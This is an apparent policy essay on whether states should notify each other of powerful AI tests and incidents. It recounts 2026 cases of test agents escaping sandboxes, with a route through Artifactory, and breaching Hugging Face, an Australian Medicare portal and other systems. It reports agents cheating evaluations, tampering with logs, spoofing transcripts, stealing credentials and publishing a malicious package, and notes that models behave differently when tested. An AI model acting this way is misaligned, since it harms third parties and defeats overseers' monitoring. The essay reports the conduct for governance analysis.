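# Should States Have to Tell Each Other When They Test Powerful AI?

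## What a duty to inform would cover

A duty to inform requires a state to tell other states about a dangerous activity or event under its jurisdiction. States have accepted such duties for nuclear accidents, industrial accidents and shared rivers. A similar duty for AI would require a government to warn other states when someone tests a powerful AI system on its territory or under its authority, or when such a test goes wrong.

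### A three-day test

A company in State A wants to know how well its newest, unreleased model can break into computers. It starts several hundred AI agents, programs that let the model issue commands and act on the results, and gives them practice targets on a network that its engineers believe is sealed off. But one wrong setting has left the network connected to the internet. On the second day, some of the agents leave the practice targets and enter a hospital supplier's server in State B, where they copy files and create a user account. On the third day, an engineer notices unexpected traffic and cuts the connection. The company now knows that something happened, but not how far the agents got.

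A duty to inform might have required State A to send a warning before the test, but State A had no reason to single out State B. The agents were supposed to stay inside, and once outside they could have reached almost any country. On the second day, State B may see an intruder while State A's government knows nothing. On the third day, the company knows, but its government can warn State B only after the company reports to it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, made this point about Washington and Beijing in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other.

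State B would want the message quickly because it can examine only its own server, and from there an accident can look like an attack. The company's logs show plainly that the three-day test was an accident, but State B cannot see them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, drew this distinction among AI incidents, separating accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the same worry about the two largest AI powers, saying it is unclear how either would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

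### How developers train models and test agents

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Developers start with random weights and have the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. After a great many repetitions, the model can write prose and computer code. Developers then train it further by having people or software grade its answers and its attempts at tasks, and the algorithm reinforces whatever was graded well. Nobody specifies everything the finished model will be able to do, so somebody has to run it to find out.

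On its own, a model only produces output such as text. It becomes an agent when software carries out the commands in that text, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle, sometimes for days. To test an agent, the tester sets a task, supplies tools such as a command line or a browser, and decides how to score the outcome. The agent usually works in a sandbox, a group of computers isolated from all others. Testers tend to run the same task many times because the model's output varies between runs, and they read the logs afterwards to see how the agent did the task.

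Developers normally train released models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters to block what the training misses. A tester who leaves these safeguards on learns how well they work, but may learn little about what the model could do without them for someone who stole the weights or got around the refusals. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore sometimes switch the safeguards off. If the sandbox then fails, the least restrained version of the model gets out.

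Testers also have practical reasons to give an agent internet access. Many ordinary jobs involve downloading a software package or looking something up, and an agent with no connection fails at them for reasons unrelated to its ability. A connection also makes the test more realistic. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports evidence that AI systems can change their behaviour strategically when they detect an evaluation, and a bare, artificial network presumably makes an evaluation easier to detect. One compromise is a partial connection, such as one that reaches only a list of approved addresses, but this adds a setting that someone can get wrong.

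Testing and training are hard to separate here. An agent in training also acts in a practice environment with tools and a score, and an open route to the internet is just as dangerous there. The two differ in purpose, because a tester wants to learn what a system can or will do, whereas training is meant to change the system. A duty that covers only "tests" would leave out a training run with exactly the same fault.

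### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it, and they cannot promptly stop it. If an agent exceeds its limits but halts at the first alarm, its operators have kept control. In the three-day test, the agents crossed their limits on the second day, and nobody stopped them because nobody knew. It seems right to count this as loss of control, since people cannot stop behavior they don't know about, but it would be better to settle the point in the text.

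Whether the three-day test counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found no consensus. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would cover the test. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, limits the term to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The test would not qualify, because cutting one connection ended it. If a treaty used the phrase without defining it, State A could choose a definition under which it didn't have to give notice.

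Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single term "loss of control" with three degrees, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. In its summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research urges lawmakers to distinguish between the degrees and attach different obligations to each.

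The scheme is useful, but it does not transfer directly to a rule between states. The upper limit of deviation is an economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events, and a loss too small to register nationally in the United States could be serious for a small State B. Classifying an event in time is also difficult. On the third day the test looks like a deviation, but the company has not finished reading its logs. A government that waits until it is confident of the degree may send its warning after someone has already used the files, or the agents' stolen credentials, for some further purpose.

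A distinction from Stix and colleagues is more helpful for describing what went wrong. They separate a system's affordances, the means it has of affecting the world, from its permissions, the authority its operators give it to use those means. The agents had permission to attack the practice network, but their affordances included the whole internet. A notice to State B could describe that gap without attributing hostile intent to the agents or explaining why they behaved as they did.

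In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues called loss of control hypothetical and wrote that hard evidence of the potential for it did not yet exist. That judgement predates the tests later that year in which agents entered outside systems. Their scale of warning levels has a gap. Level 1 covers signs that appear exclusively in research environments or controlled evaluations, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in production, meaning in systems already in use. The three-day test falls between the two, because it began as a controlled evaluation and ended on a hospital supplier's working server.

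### What a notice is, and what it is not

A state gives prior notification before a test begins and incident notification after something has gone wrong. A government can accept either duty without the other, and neither requires it to ask permission, hold talks, publish a report or pay for damage. If negotiators do not separate notification from these other obligations, governments that object to one of them are likely to resist notification too.

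The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies and develops international law, separated most of these acts in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles predate modern AI and cover only activities that risk significant harm in other states "through their physical consequences", so whether they apply to a computer intrusion is debatable. Their terms are still useful. The "State of origin", here State A, is the state where the activity takes place or which has jurisdiction or control over it.

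| Act | What it asks of State A | In the three-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notification | To warn states at risk before the activity starts | A message before day one, when nobody can single out State B |
| Incident notification | To warn the affected state at once | A message to State B on day three |
| Consultation | To discuss precautions in good faith | State B asks for a better seal on the network; State A listens, then decides |
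| Consent | To wait for permission | State B could forbid the test |
| Publication | To inform the public | A safety report, perhaps weeks later |
| Liability | To answer for the damage | Compensation for the hospital supplier |

The articles give affected states no veto. If consultations fail, the state of origin may go ahead, though it must still take the others' interests into account. But under the International Law Commission's rule on prior notification, the state of origin must wait up to six months for the other state's reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. That delay is tolerable for a dam or a chemical plant, but it would work much like a veto for a model that its developer means to test this week and replace within the year. A drafter who wants to require only notice should write that the test may start on its planned date whether or not anyone has answered.

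Under the articles, a state must also require operators to get its permission before any activity that carries the risk. This authorisation is between the government and the operator, and gives foreign states no say. But a government can't give other states advance notice of a test it doesn't know about, so prior notification requires some domestic system of licensing or advance reporting. Incident notification requires only a rule that developers report when things go wrong.

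The International Law Commission also dealt with cases where a state, despite its efforts, identifies an affected state only after the activity has begun. The first state must then notify the affected one as soon as it has the information and has had a reasonable time to work out which states are concerned. The standard is stricter in an emergency, when the state must give notice "without delay", which the commentary explains as immediately upon learning of the emergency. In the three-day test, that leaves open whether the duty starts when the engineer learns of the emergency or when the government does.

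Developers publish safety reports for customers, researchers and the public rather than for a state such as State B. The reports often come out around the release of a model, and they omit whatever might help an attacker. State B needs some of what they leave out, such as the server's address and the flaw that let the agents in. The articles treat informing the public as a separate obligation, which includes asking the people at risk for their views.

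The International Law Commission left liability out of the articles and provided that emergency measures do not affect any later claim. Keeping liability separate protects the flow of notices, because if a warning counted as an admission of liability, a company's lawyers would have every reason to withhold it until they knew how much the company might owe.

### Who runs the test

The tester in the example is a private company, but it could as easily be a public body. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a statement from the UK government (2023) that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute was to run its own evaluations, alone or with outside organisations, and would have no responsibility for decisions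 on release. The institute is a civilian body, but a military or intelligence service may test the same kind of model for use in operations, and would often prefer to keep the model's existence secret.

In all three cases the duty to inform falls on the state, because a company has no power to join a treaty and cannot be held to one. The state can also order companies to report and instruct its own agencies to do so. The International Law Commission therefore applied prior notification both to activities that the state plans itself and to those of private entities. Where a private operator is in charge, the state must set up and apply suitable regulation, but it does not have to supervise the work directly.

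State A also might not be able to excuse its silence by saying that the company never told it. The general obligation in the articles is due diligence, the care expected of a good government, which includes taking appropriate measures to find out which activities carry the risk. If a company lied to a government that had a working reporting system, that government would be in a much better position than one that had never asked companies to report.

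Where a warning is likely to be held up depends on who runs the test. With a company, the obstacle is between the developer and its government. With a civilian institute, the tester is part of the state, and the technical staff who know what happened need only a route to the officials who deal with other governments. With an armed service, the state knows and may choose not to tell others. The International Law Commission allowed a state to withhold data vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, provided it still gives as much information as possible, such as a general description of the risk. The commentary ties this exception to prior notice, the exchange of information during an activity and public information, but doesn't mention emergency notice. On that reading, a military tester could keep the model's design secret but would still have to warn State B about the server,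 which is a sensible division for AI too.

Sometimes more than one state is in that position. Suppose the company has its offices in State A but rents the computers for the test in State C. The articles treat territory as the dominant basis of jurisdiction. When several states have jurisdiction over an activity, the articles require each of them to comply, jointly where appropriate. State C could then have to notify State B about a test that State C had never heard of.

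A duty to inform raises three questions: whether states should owe each other these notices at all, how a notice should originate and reach the right government, and how other states could check that nobody had hidden a test or misreported one. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

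## Tests in 2026 that reached outside systems, and who was told

Events much like the three-day test happened several times in 2026. Agents under test left the systems their testers had given them and entered computers belonging to companies and, in Australia, to the government. In the best-documented cases, the testers found out late, and one victim learned of the intrusion only because the tester wrote to it. Published records cover two cases almost day by day, but the records of the others have gaps, often in the dates that matter for a duty to inform.

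### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a flaw in software and write a working attack on it. OpenAI described this as routine testing in its technical report on the incident. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. The models worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal copy of Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog.

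The agents got out through Artifactory, after signs of trouble that began in the spring. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that it could not complete offline, and it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded, helped by tips on a message board that agents had improvised from files in Artifactory. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Artifactory crashed on 4 July, and the next day investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

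Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the evaluation. They inferred that Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face production server return its own files, including credentials. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 production workers of the platform's dataset server and downloaded four private code repositories.

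Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the same title as the investigation that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A developer that drafts a notice from its own logs may therefore be working from a partly false record.

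Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who retells the company's account. On 16 July it published a disclosure and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had identified the intruder as an autonomous AI-agent system but did not know which model powered it.

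On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure started its investigation. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation, so each company held part of the evidence. A channel that only carries notices from the state of origin would have missed this, because the victim's reply helped to confirm the connection.

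Prior notification would probably have achieved little here. OpenAI thought the test was routine and sealed, so a notice would have named no target and given Hugging Face nothing to act on. An early incident notification might have done more. On 26 May, 46 days before the breach of Hugging Face's production systems began, agents in unrelated research used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Still, Hugging Face would have learned from a report in May that OpenAI's agents were getting out and using its customers' accounts.

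A duty to report would, on its own, have made almost no difference in July, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection. The week's delay was between the breach and its discovery. Law enforcement knew of an intrusion by 16 July but didn't know who was responsible, so no government could have told another where the agents came from until OpenAI or Hugging Face had worked it out.

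### The Medicare statistics portal

In the other well-documented case, on 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine, a task few people would call dangerous. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

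According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, researchers and academics use the portal for aggregated data, and the agent first went there for ordinary statistics. When the site blocked its access to certain information, the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

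Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the incident. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed its past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. At 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia address that collects security tips from the public.

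The first notice was fairly good. OpenAI explained that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and that it had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. That account is unconfirmed. If it is correct, the notice missed something Services Australia needed to know to secure the system.

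The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, until the agency's cybersecurity team made its daily check of the inbox. The team began to validate the report on Monday, 14 September, and confirmed the flaw the next day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI had sent the email. OpenAI had had an easier opportunity to tell the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Marles about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

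Prior notification would have been useless in this case too, but for a different reason. The agent was supposed to be on the internet, and its task was to look up public health spending, so a rule on tests of dangerous capabilities would not have covered it. Incident notification would have helped, because a message on 12 August would have given Services Australia 29 more days to close the hole. A message during the first 55 days, however, would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely. Australia's government had no information to pass on, and OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency directly, so its warning did not depend on the US government.

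### What Australia's inquiry heard

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the agent. On 6 October, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney.

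Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his testimony that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, though it had since concluded that it was better to inform people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports the second reason, that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, looked for technical counterparts, and not thought of going to ministers. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. That is probably the most important testimony the committee heard for a duty to inform, because it means the affected state was relying entirely on the tester's honesty.

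The committee also learned that the Medicare incident was one of many. Information Age reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend, and had confirmed that agents accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Two weeks earlier, Marles had described the agent's contact with three other sites as entirely normal. An early notice can be accurate about one server and still leave a government unaware of how many others are involved.

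Kwon told the committee that OpenAI was reviewing tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day, so few government agencies could repeat it even if OpenAI gave them the logs.

Kwon told the same hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and that an alarm went off if they used the internet in a way they were not meant to. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales state government to another hack within 48 hours, the week before he testified. KBC's report does not make clear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from the alarm. Even so, OpenAI gave notice far faster than in the Medicare case, and the improvement came as much from monitoring as from a new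 willingness to report.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents and would welcome a rule requiring them to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, HeadTopics reported. OpenAI's email evidently did not count as a formal report.

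The government ran a rapid review of its own, led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November, Albanese released its 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make immediate reporting mandatory for AI companies, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the published review created no new duty.

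### Breaches in other companies' tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

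As in other cases, prior notification would not have warned governments about the configuration errors, since Anthropic presumably didn't know about them either. Incident notification matters more for the package than for the three breaches, because anyone in the world can download from PyPI. The 15 systems could have been in several countries, and their owners had no reason to connect a bad package with an AI test. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites and found none. KBC reports that Anthropic made this search in the wake of the Hugging Face attack. Publicity about that attack also led to OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach.

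Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The outlet describes this as the first known case of an AI breaking out of a controlled test into real systems, although Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations had begun in April. The article does not name the companies or say when Google found out, so it is unclear whether anyone was notified, or how quickly.

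Contractors sometimes run these tests for developers. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, set up a hacking exercise that was meant to be isolated from the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a configuration error had left the exercise connected and that the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The model attacked the real website, treating it as part of the exercise.

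Unlike in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the agent here was doing roughly what its tester had asked, but to the wrong machine. Prior notification would not have warned the website's owner, because Irregular didn't know that the name was taken. An incident notification would have been simple to write, since there was one site and one cause, but the contractor would first have had to tell OpenAI or a government. The contractor, the developer and the website could also each be in a different country.

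Other incidents involving OpenAI's agents attracted less attention. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had run their own message board on a German wiki and that OpenAI was preparing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*, citing the New York Times, says that agents, uninstructed, also tried to get into the statistics site Data USA and a digital library at the University of New Mexico.

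### How long the notices took

The table shows how many days passed from the start of each event until the victim first received notice, and until the tester or the government gave a public account. "Unknown" means no account cited here gives the date.

| Case | Event (2026) | Tester knew | Notice to victim | Made public | Event to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 10 days |
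| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 84 days | 98 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown | 91 to 120 days, if the first breach was in April |
| Three companies (Gemini) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Real website (Irregular, OpenAI model) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 August | Unknown | Unknown |
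| UK AI Security Institute test (OpenAI model) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 August | Unknown | Unknown |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| New South Wales (OpenAI) | About late September | Unknown | About late September | By 6 October | Up to 2 days, or longer if the clock started at the alarm | Unknown |

For Medicare, the count is 83 days using Australian dates, or 92 if it runs to the day the prime minister's office learned of the breach. The longer count may be the fairer measure for a duty owed to a state. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days after agents entered its production systems and before the tester knew it was responsible.

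Two rows in the table have both a firm start date and a firm notice date, and OpenAI supplied the key dates for both. OpenAI alone has warned more than 100 organisations, so the table shows only a small part of what happened, and probably the part that companies, victims and governments found hardest to keep quiet.

### Which cases crossed a border, and what governments knew

The Medicare and New South Wales cases crossed a border, because an American company's agents entered Australian government systems. The German wiki case probably did too. The attempts on the New Mexico library and Data USA apparently stayed inside the United States. The countries are unknown for the three organisations in the Anthropic cases, the three companies in the Gemini cases and the website in Irregular's exercise.

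The Hugging Face breach was the most serious of the well-documented ones, but it is hard to classify. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so a duty owed only to other states might not have applied. But people all over the world keep work on the platform, and one GPT-5.6 agent copied rows from a private dataset there into a public one. If the dataset's owner was abroad, the breach had a foreign victim. OpenAI could hardly have found that out without asking Hugging Face who the owner was.

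The UK AI Security Institute's case is the only one in which a government body ran the test. Willison lists it as an accidental attack during an evaluation of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI covered it in the same public post as Irregular's case. In the other cases, a government had to wait for a company, a contractor or a victim to report what had happened. In this one, Britain knew enough to warn another government once the institute's testers understood what had happened. It is not known whether the target was abroad or whether Britain sent such a warning.

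## Whether states should be obliged to inform each other

The case for requiring governments to warn each other is strong once something has gone wrong, but much weaker before a test begins. The late warnings of 2026 do not settle whether governments should accept such a duty, because a warning has drawbacks for the sender and may be of little use to the recipient.

### Why states might owe each other a warning

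Very few countries create most of the risk. The United States and China make the world's most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, cite a Stanford report in which American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Other countries share the danger from an escaped agent without having a say in the test. They also use the finished models and so gain from the testing, but Services Australia gained nothing from the research run that broke into its portal. A warning is a modest request, since the test can still go ahead.

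A warning also helps because the developer and the victim usually hold different parts of the evidence. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) treats this split as one of three conditions that together justify raising the alarm before harm occurs. The other two are a short time to intervene and a high probability of severe, irreversible harm if nobody acts. The paper focuses on models already in use, but the conditions can be applied to tests. The Hugging Face breach would have met the first two, because the evidence was split and there was only about a day to intervene, but severe, irreversible harm was much less likely. Under these conditions, a government would seldom have to warn others before harm occurs. Once an agent is inside someone's server, the argument for a quick warning is simpler, because the victim can change its passwords and look for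 whatever the agent left behind.

The danger of mistaking an accident for an attack is greatest between rivals. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagined an autonomous American military system malfunctioning in the South China Sea. The United States would want to tell China's armed forces that the system's actions were unintended. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that contact points and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The two countries' existing channels are too slow for this. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. In the three-day test, a call requested on the second day would have come after the company had cut the connection.

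The United States and China have successfully reassured each other at least once. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes how General Mark Milley used the telephone link in autumn 2020 to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. It is harder to reassure another state about an AI accident, because a state that had launched a real attack would also call it an accident. A notice is better evidence than a later denial if it arrives before State B has complained and includes server addresses and times that State B can compare with its own records.

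A fixed rule would also let other states draw conclusions from silence. At present, if State B hears nothing, State A may have had no incident, may not know of one, or may have decided to keep quiet. Freeman and McFarland point out that Beijing also tends to suspend communications during a crisis. If notices are optional, Washington can't tell whether a missing one has to do with the incident or with an unrelated quarrel. Under a duty with a deadline, a government that knew of an incident and kept quiet would be deliberately breaking a promise. If the duty were written down, a developer's staff would also know whom to call, which might have spared Australia some of the delay over Medicare.

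### Objections and replies

Critics of prior notification worry most about losing secrecy. A government that announces a test tells its rival that it has a model worth testing and roughly when the model will be ready. Freeman and McFarland quote Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who argues that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate and a high level of secrecy ahead of reassurance. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot act as openly as the United States. Both were writing about armed forces, but a state that is behind in AI could reason in the same way. A notice that gave only a date range, a type of hazard and a telephone number would reveal fairly little, but a rival that collected such notices for a year would learn how fast the sender was moving. An incident notice reveals less, because it mainly describes a flaw and a target, and the victim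 may already have some of that information, as Hugging Face did.

Advance notice might also help a thief or a saboteur by showing when a model was running, perhaps with its safeguards off. The notice could omit the location and the developer's name to reduce this risk. Besides, the rivals most able to exploit a date are probably watching already. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, calls security "shockingly lax" even at the largest American laboratories and thinks that Chinese intelligence has had the easier task. An incident notice carries a different risk, since the escape route may still be open when the state sends it. The sender can give State B the details of its own server at once and describe the escape route after closing it.

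Too many notices would also cause problems. Developers test constantly, and if every test of a dangerous capability required a notice, nearly all the notices would lead to nothing. Officials might stop reading them, or a nervous minister might mistake one for a threat. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread at first, even without a large volume of notices. Elmgren and Koh nevertheless want regular, non-emergency exchanges, so that the people at each end know how to use the channel. Governments could address both concerns by keeping routine messages separate from urgent ones. Ruhl has also suggested a text-based hotline on which an official could acknowledge a message without replying. But these measures would not justify a rule requiring advance notice of every risky test. Incident notices would not be rare either, judging by the number of warnings OpenAI has already sent.

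A duty to inform might put honest states at a disadvantage to those that cheat. Relations between Washington and Beijing give some support to this fear. American defence officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and in 2023 Beijing refused a call about the balloon that the United States had shot down. A government may also stay silent because it knows too little. Lee and Hedlin point out that the leading companies in both countries do not currently supply the information that a channel would need.

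But an honest state loses far less under an agreement to inform than under an agreement to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A state that only sends notices can keep developing. An incident notice also protects its sender even if the other side never sends one, because the sender's own agents might look like attackers. Prior notices depend much more on reciprocity.

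Finally, many governments might be unable to use a warning. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty had no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, which suggests that they also lack some of what they would need to handle a foreign notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that allied defenders need access to the same capabilities that producer states have reason to restrict, such as finding software flaws automatically. A small state that learns of a powerful hacking model being tested abroad may have no comparable tool to check its hospitals' software. This objection is mostly right about prior notification, unless help comes with the warning. An incident notice is easier to act on. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal within five days of the email, and most governments can take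 a server offline or reset a password. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in July 2026 that the ability to withstand and recover from disruption will matter more if AI incidents spread through infrastructure and supply chains, and a government is more likely to recover if it knows what happened.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the fear of sabotage. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, as a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They assume that the first state to control superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate the others. Under MAIM, rival states know this and watch each other's progress. If one of them sees a project that threatens its survival, it disables the project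 with cyberattacks or, if the conflict escalates, missile strikes on data centres. Because each state expects its rivals to do this, none gains by trying to dominate. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before one.

A state under such a threat has good reason to explain its harmless projects. In Arnold's example, an American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead, and activates its sabotage plans, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. A credible notice could prevent that mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues also see the threat as leverage, because a state that wants its rivals not to attack its data centres has to let them see what happens there. Notices could also replace some spying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that the threat largely requires security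 strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups but weak enough for rival countries to see each other's progress. A government that could learn the essentials from a notice it believed would depend less on its rival's weak security.

The incentives reverse when a project really is close to superintelligence, because a truthful notice would give the rival a reason to strike. Arnold expects a state in that position to understate its progress and perhaps to spread false information, so notices might be most complete for the tests that nobody fears. Governments would also be less willing to report incidents, since admitting that they had lost control of a powerful system might give a rival a pretext to bomb the data centre for everyone's protection. And because sabotage can make a test go wrong, a government might suspect its rival and delay the notice while it investigated.

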